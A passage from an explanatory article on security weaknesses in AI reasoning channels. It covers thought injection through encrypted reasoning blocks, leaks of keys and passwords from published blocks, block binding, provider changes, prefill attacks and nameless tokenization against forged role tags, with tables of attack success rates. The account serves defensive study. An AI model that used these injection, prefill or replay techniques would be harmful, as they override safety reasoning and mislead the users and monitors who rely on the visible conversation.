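Unlike forged reasoning in a document, these blocks didn't have to imitate the model's own reasoning, because a model from the same provider had written them and they arrived in the reasoning channel itself. Neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation could see them. But Panfilov and colleagues give no success rates and didn't test the same instructions in plain text, so it is unclear how much hiding them in the reasoning channel helped.

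### What the public blocks contained

Developers often publish logs of their agents' work, including encrypted blocks that the developers cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then flagged private information in 1,028 of them.

That is only 0.3% of the blocks, but the leaks came from 328 sessions, or 4.9% of all sessions. Sessions from real users contained 62 API keys (codes that give access to a paid service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other items. The totals of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials also include data about fictional people from agent tests.

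In the real users' sessions, 64 of 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Often the user had asked the agent to remove secrets from a session before publication, and the agent listed them in its reasoning to find them. This created another copy that the user could not see.

### Tying a block to its conversation

The simplest repair is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random reference number. This requires more storage and a more complicated service. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also propose a way to tie each block to its user, its session and the block before it:

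tₙ₊₁ = H( user ‖ session ‖ H(tₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁ )

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of text. tₙ represents the preceding block, and the salts are extra strings mixed into the fingerprint. The provider stores the fingerprint in the authenticated part of the next block and recomputes it when that block comes back. If someone copies the fifth block of Alice's session into Bob's, the user, the session and the preceding block all differ, so the fingerprints don't match and the provider rejects the block.

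A strict chain would disrupt ordinary use because people shorten long conversations, branch them and switch models partway through, and removing a block would invalidate every later one. The researchers therefore suggest guaranteeing only that the remaining blocks are in their original order. They acknowledge that someone could still replay a complete conversation. The only remedy for blocks already in public logs is to retire the old keys, which would also break legitimate old sessions.

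Even with perfect binding, the model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so anyone who can persuade the model to repeat that reasoning doesn't need to break the encryption. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" and recommend also training models to refuse requests to repeat it.

### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out their attacks after informing the providers. In its *Release notes*, Anthropic has since documented several new rules that it introduced with new models between September and November 2026.

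| Model that wrote the block | Accounts subject to the history check | Works only in the same or a linked account | Other models that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Created since August 31, 2026 | No | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Created since August 31, 2026 | No | Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Created since August 31, 2026 | Yes | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
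| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Created since August 31, 2026 | Yes | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All | Yes | Mythos 5.2 |

Under the history check, a block is valid only if the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote it. If any of these differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to continue without the block. When a block comes from the wrong account or an incompatible model, Anthropic's software drops it without an error.

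Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the main reason for the history check, because users had been able to make Claude print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before a block. The account rule also protects private information in leaked transcripts.

Anthropic doesn't mention hidden injections there, but both rules should make them harder. A block from another conversation fails the history check, and a poisoned public session loses its blocks when someone opens it in an unrelated account. Where only the history check applies, the attacker would have to keep the text that prompted the malicious thought, and the user could find it in the conversation.

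The rules are looser for blocks from older models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors, and the account rule doesn't apply to those blocks. The guide also advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to delete every reasoning block after the secret's first appearance.

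There is less information about the other providers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6.2, released on November 17, 2026, changed how reasoning carries over when a developer edits the earlier conversation, but the entry doesn't describe the new rule. OpenAI already had some kind of binding in February, when *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) described requests that failed because an encrypted block came from a different organization. This is hard to reconcile with Green's success in May, unless OpenAI applied the check only to some customers or services. The evidence that Google made a repair is that the researchers' attacks stopped working.

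### Limits on prefill

Anthropic's 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, promoted prefill as a way to enforce an output format or keep Claude in character. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the remaining 4.5 models now accept it, and only when thinking is off. Sonnet 4.5 was due for retirement on November 30, 2026.

Other providers were more permissive when Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in July. All the Gemini models they tried accepted a prefilled answer. Every GPT and Gemini model, as well as the Claude 4.5 models, continued from an encrypted block that the customer placed at the start of the current turn. A ban on typed prefills therefore does little unless the provider also checks where encrypted blocks come from.

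Companies that host open-weight models may allow prefill in the reasoning itself. Panfilov and colleagues used one such host to start Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of a recovered Opus 4.8 trace. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. On science and mathematics questions, the overlap in words and short phrases between its answers and those of Opus rose from 0.160 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap for Inkling, a comparison model, rose only from 0.205 to 0.217. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove Kimi K3's developers trained it on Claude's reasoning. Still, the result shows that a very short prefill can affect an answer that the outsider never edits.

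Restricting prefill stops customers from replacing a model's safety assessment or closing its reasoning early, two attacks that worked well on gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic has also removed other ways to suppress reasoning. Customers cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 and the Fable models. The 5.1 and 5.2 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also reject requests that force the model to call a tool. On older models, such requests made the response start with the call and skip the reasoning.

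These restrictions do nothing against imitation reasoning in messages and documents, and they prevent outside researchers from testing closed models with inserted sentences.

### Role tags that text cannot produce

A tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens a model reads. In most open-weight models, one tokenizer processes the whole conversation, so a role tag typed in a message gets the same reserved number as a genuine one.

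*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) makes the reserved tokens for role tags "nameless", meaning that no text can produce them. The software first lays out the conversation with placeholders for the messages. Where the layout calls for a role tag, the software writes the reserved number directly. It converts everything else with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't link a tag's text to its reserved number. A typed tag therefore becomes ordinary pieces of text, and the message keeps every character.

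The researchers found that typed text could produce a reserved token in the tokenizers of all 256 popular open-weight models they examined. The usual software option for preventing this still left 56.6% of the models vulnerable, including 84.7% of the Qwen models. It most often missed the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

They then gave five models 296 ordinary tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, and planted an instruction to output a certain string. They compared their method with deleting tags from messages (stripping), replacing tags with a placeholder (masking) and swapping the tags' characters for lookalikes (escaping).

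| Test | No defence | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain instruction | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Success with misspelled tags | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Success of forged user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Success of forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Success of forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
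| Correct handling of text that contains tags | 8.5% | 2.2% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 59.9% |

Nameless tokenization was the best defence against forged tool results, though only two of the models had a tool role and nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B. It was also by far the best at preserving text that legitimately contains tags, such as a log of an agent's work. But it barely reduced the success of forged user messages and made forged system messages more successful.

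Nameless tokenization helped more when the system prompt warned the model to treat the user's text as data. The success rate of forged user messages then fell from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B. Stripping lowered the rates further, to 45.3% and 0.7%, so the main reasons to use nameless tokenization are that it keeps messages intact and covers every reserved token without a list of forbidden strings.

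No tokenizer can stop ordinary text from looking like the start of a new message. This is why the attack with misspelled tags succeeded 93.0% of the time, even though the tags never became reserved tokens. Text that imitates a model's reasoning style needs no tags at all, and a method that keeps every character will also keep the style. Yang and colleagues didn't test forged reasoning tags, so it is unclear how much their method would reduce thought injection.

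### Removing decisive steps to hinder copying

Encryption also prevents honest users from checking the model's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models. Providers could also publish the traces but make them less useful for training.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, do this by deleting thought anchors, the sentences that earlier research had identified as especially influential. Earlier methods changed the model's word choices throughout the trace and often produced garbled or repetitive text, which a copier could recognize and discard. Hartman and colleagues describe the owner's problem as a game:

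max over D in B of [ min over A in F of E[ L(A(D); x) ] ]

Here D is the set of altered traces, B contains the alterations subtle enough to escape detection, and F contains the training methods a copier might use. L is the error the resulting student model makes on a question x, and E is the average over questions. The owner looks for subtle alterations that leave even the most capable copier with a poor student model.

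Their method, TARS, scores sentences by the attention they get from receiver heads. It then deletes a set number of sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks, and keeps the problem setup and the final answer. Because TARS edits the trace after the model has finished, the model's answer doesn't change.

Before testing the deletions, the researchers checked whether a student model picks up its teacher's anchors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and had both models score the sentences of 128 traces. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after training. The overlap between their top five sentences rose by the equivalent of less than half a sentence. The student therefore moved closer to the teacher, but the two had already agreed on most of the ranking before training.

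Hartman and colleagues report that TARS consistently made copying less effective in tests with two teacher models (7 and 12 billion parameters) and four student models (1 to 3 billion). Defenders can therefore also use even rough estimates of which sentences are influential. Receiver-head scores agreed only weakly with resampling in *Thought Anchors*, so TARS may delete some sentences that had little effect on the answer and keep others that decided it.

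The deletions can make a trace misleading as an explanation. If the trace about the number 66666 lost the sentences that express doubt and propose converting the number to decimal, a reader would see two calculations and a corrected answer, but not what led the model to check its work. Hartman and colleagues try to delete only sentences whose content the rest of the trace repeats, which keeps the calculation readable. The owner can delete more sentences for stronger protection, but this makes the gaps easier to detect.
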